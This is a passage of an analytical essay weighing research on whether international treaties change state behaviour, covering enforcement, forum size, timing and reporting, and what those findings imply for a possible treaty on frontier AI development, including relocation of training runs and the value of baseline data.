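Some evidence suggests that treaties work better with penalties. Hoffman and colleagues' synthesis linked enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, to better results in treaties outside trade and finance. It found no such link for complaint procedures, oversight or transparency rules. The researchers planned this comparison in advance, in *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, so they are less likely to have picked out a chance result. But that plan also counted "naming and shaming" as enforcement, which is much milder than a fine.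 States may also accept penalties mainly when they expect to comply. Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?* that trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement.

Trade limits and funding are plausible causes of the Montreal Protocol's success, but one treaty cannot show how much each contributed.

The evidence that smaller negotiating groups produce more effective treaties is only suggestive. In the synthesis, treaties negotiated in larger forums tended to have weaker effects, and treaties from bodies such as the World Trade Organization did better than those from UN agencies. But bodies like the WTO mostly negotiate on trade and finance, so their treaties may do better because of the subject rather than the size of the group.

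The timing of these effects is just as hard to interpret. Studies found the largest effects when states signed, much smaller ones at ratification and none at entry into force, as Hoffman explained in an article for Democracy Without Borders. He and Poirier think the talks themselves may change what governments regard as normal. A selection effect would produce the same pattern, since governments already changing their policies would sign at about that time.

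Reporting by itself has little support as a way to change behaviour, although parties cannot penalise a breach they do not know about.

### How far do the results apply to AI?

Only a few companies make frontier AI, as was true of CFCs, but the AI companies have no ready substitute to sell. Armed forces also want advanced AI, and they had no comparable interest in CFCs. If the Montreal Protocol succeeded largely because rich countries wanted to end CFCs anyway, its record is a poor guide to a treaty that requires governments to give up something they value.

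Frontier AI has military value, so security treaties are a closer comparison than health or environmental ones, and the synthesis found no measurable effect for them. But it covered only treaties with more than two countries, so it excluded the nuclear agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. Under one of these, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. This treaty is a more relevant precedent for a US–Chinese agreement than most of those in the synthesis, although it limited weapons that inspectors could count and the United States withdrew from it in 2019.

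The findings on relocation probably apply to an AI treaty too. Tobacco companies may have turned to countries with weaker rules, and countries with emissions limits under the Kyoto Protocol imported more from countries without them. AI developers could similarly rent chips in a country outside the treaty.

An AI treaty would also be harder to evaluate. Most early members might have no frontier developers, so they would appear compliant on a count of large training runs even if the treaty had no effect. The number of runs above 10²⁴ FLOP could fall simply because better algorithms made them unnecessary. If the aim is to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened, another year without one would be weak evidence that the treaty works.

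Negotiators could reduce these problems by collecting data before the treaty starts. Hoffman and colleagues argue that the tobacco convention's reporting rules should have produced the consumption figures that researchers later had to assemble. An AI treaty could require states, when they join, to declare their large training runs, computing sites and serious incidents from the previous few years. Researchers could then compare later reports with the earlier trend and check whether training had moved to countries outside the treaty.
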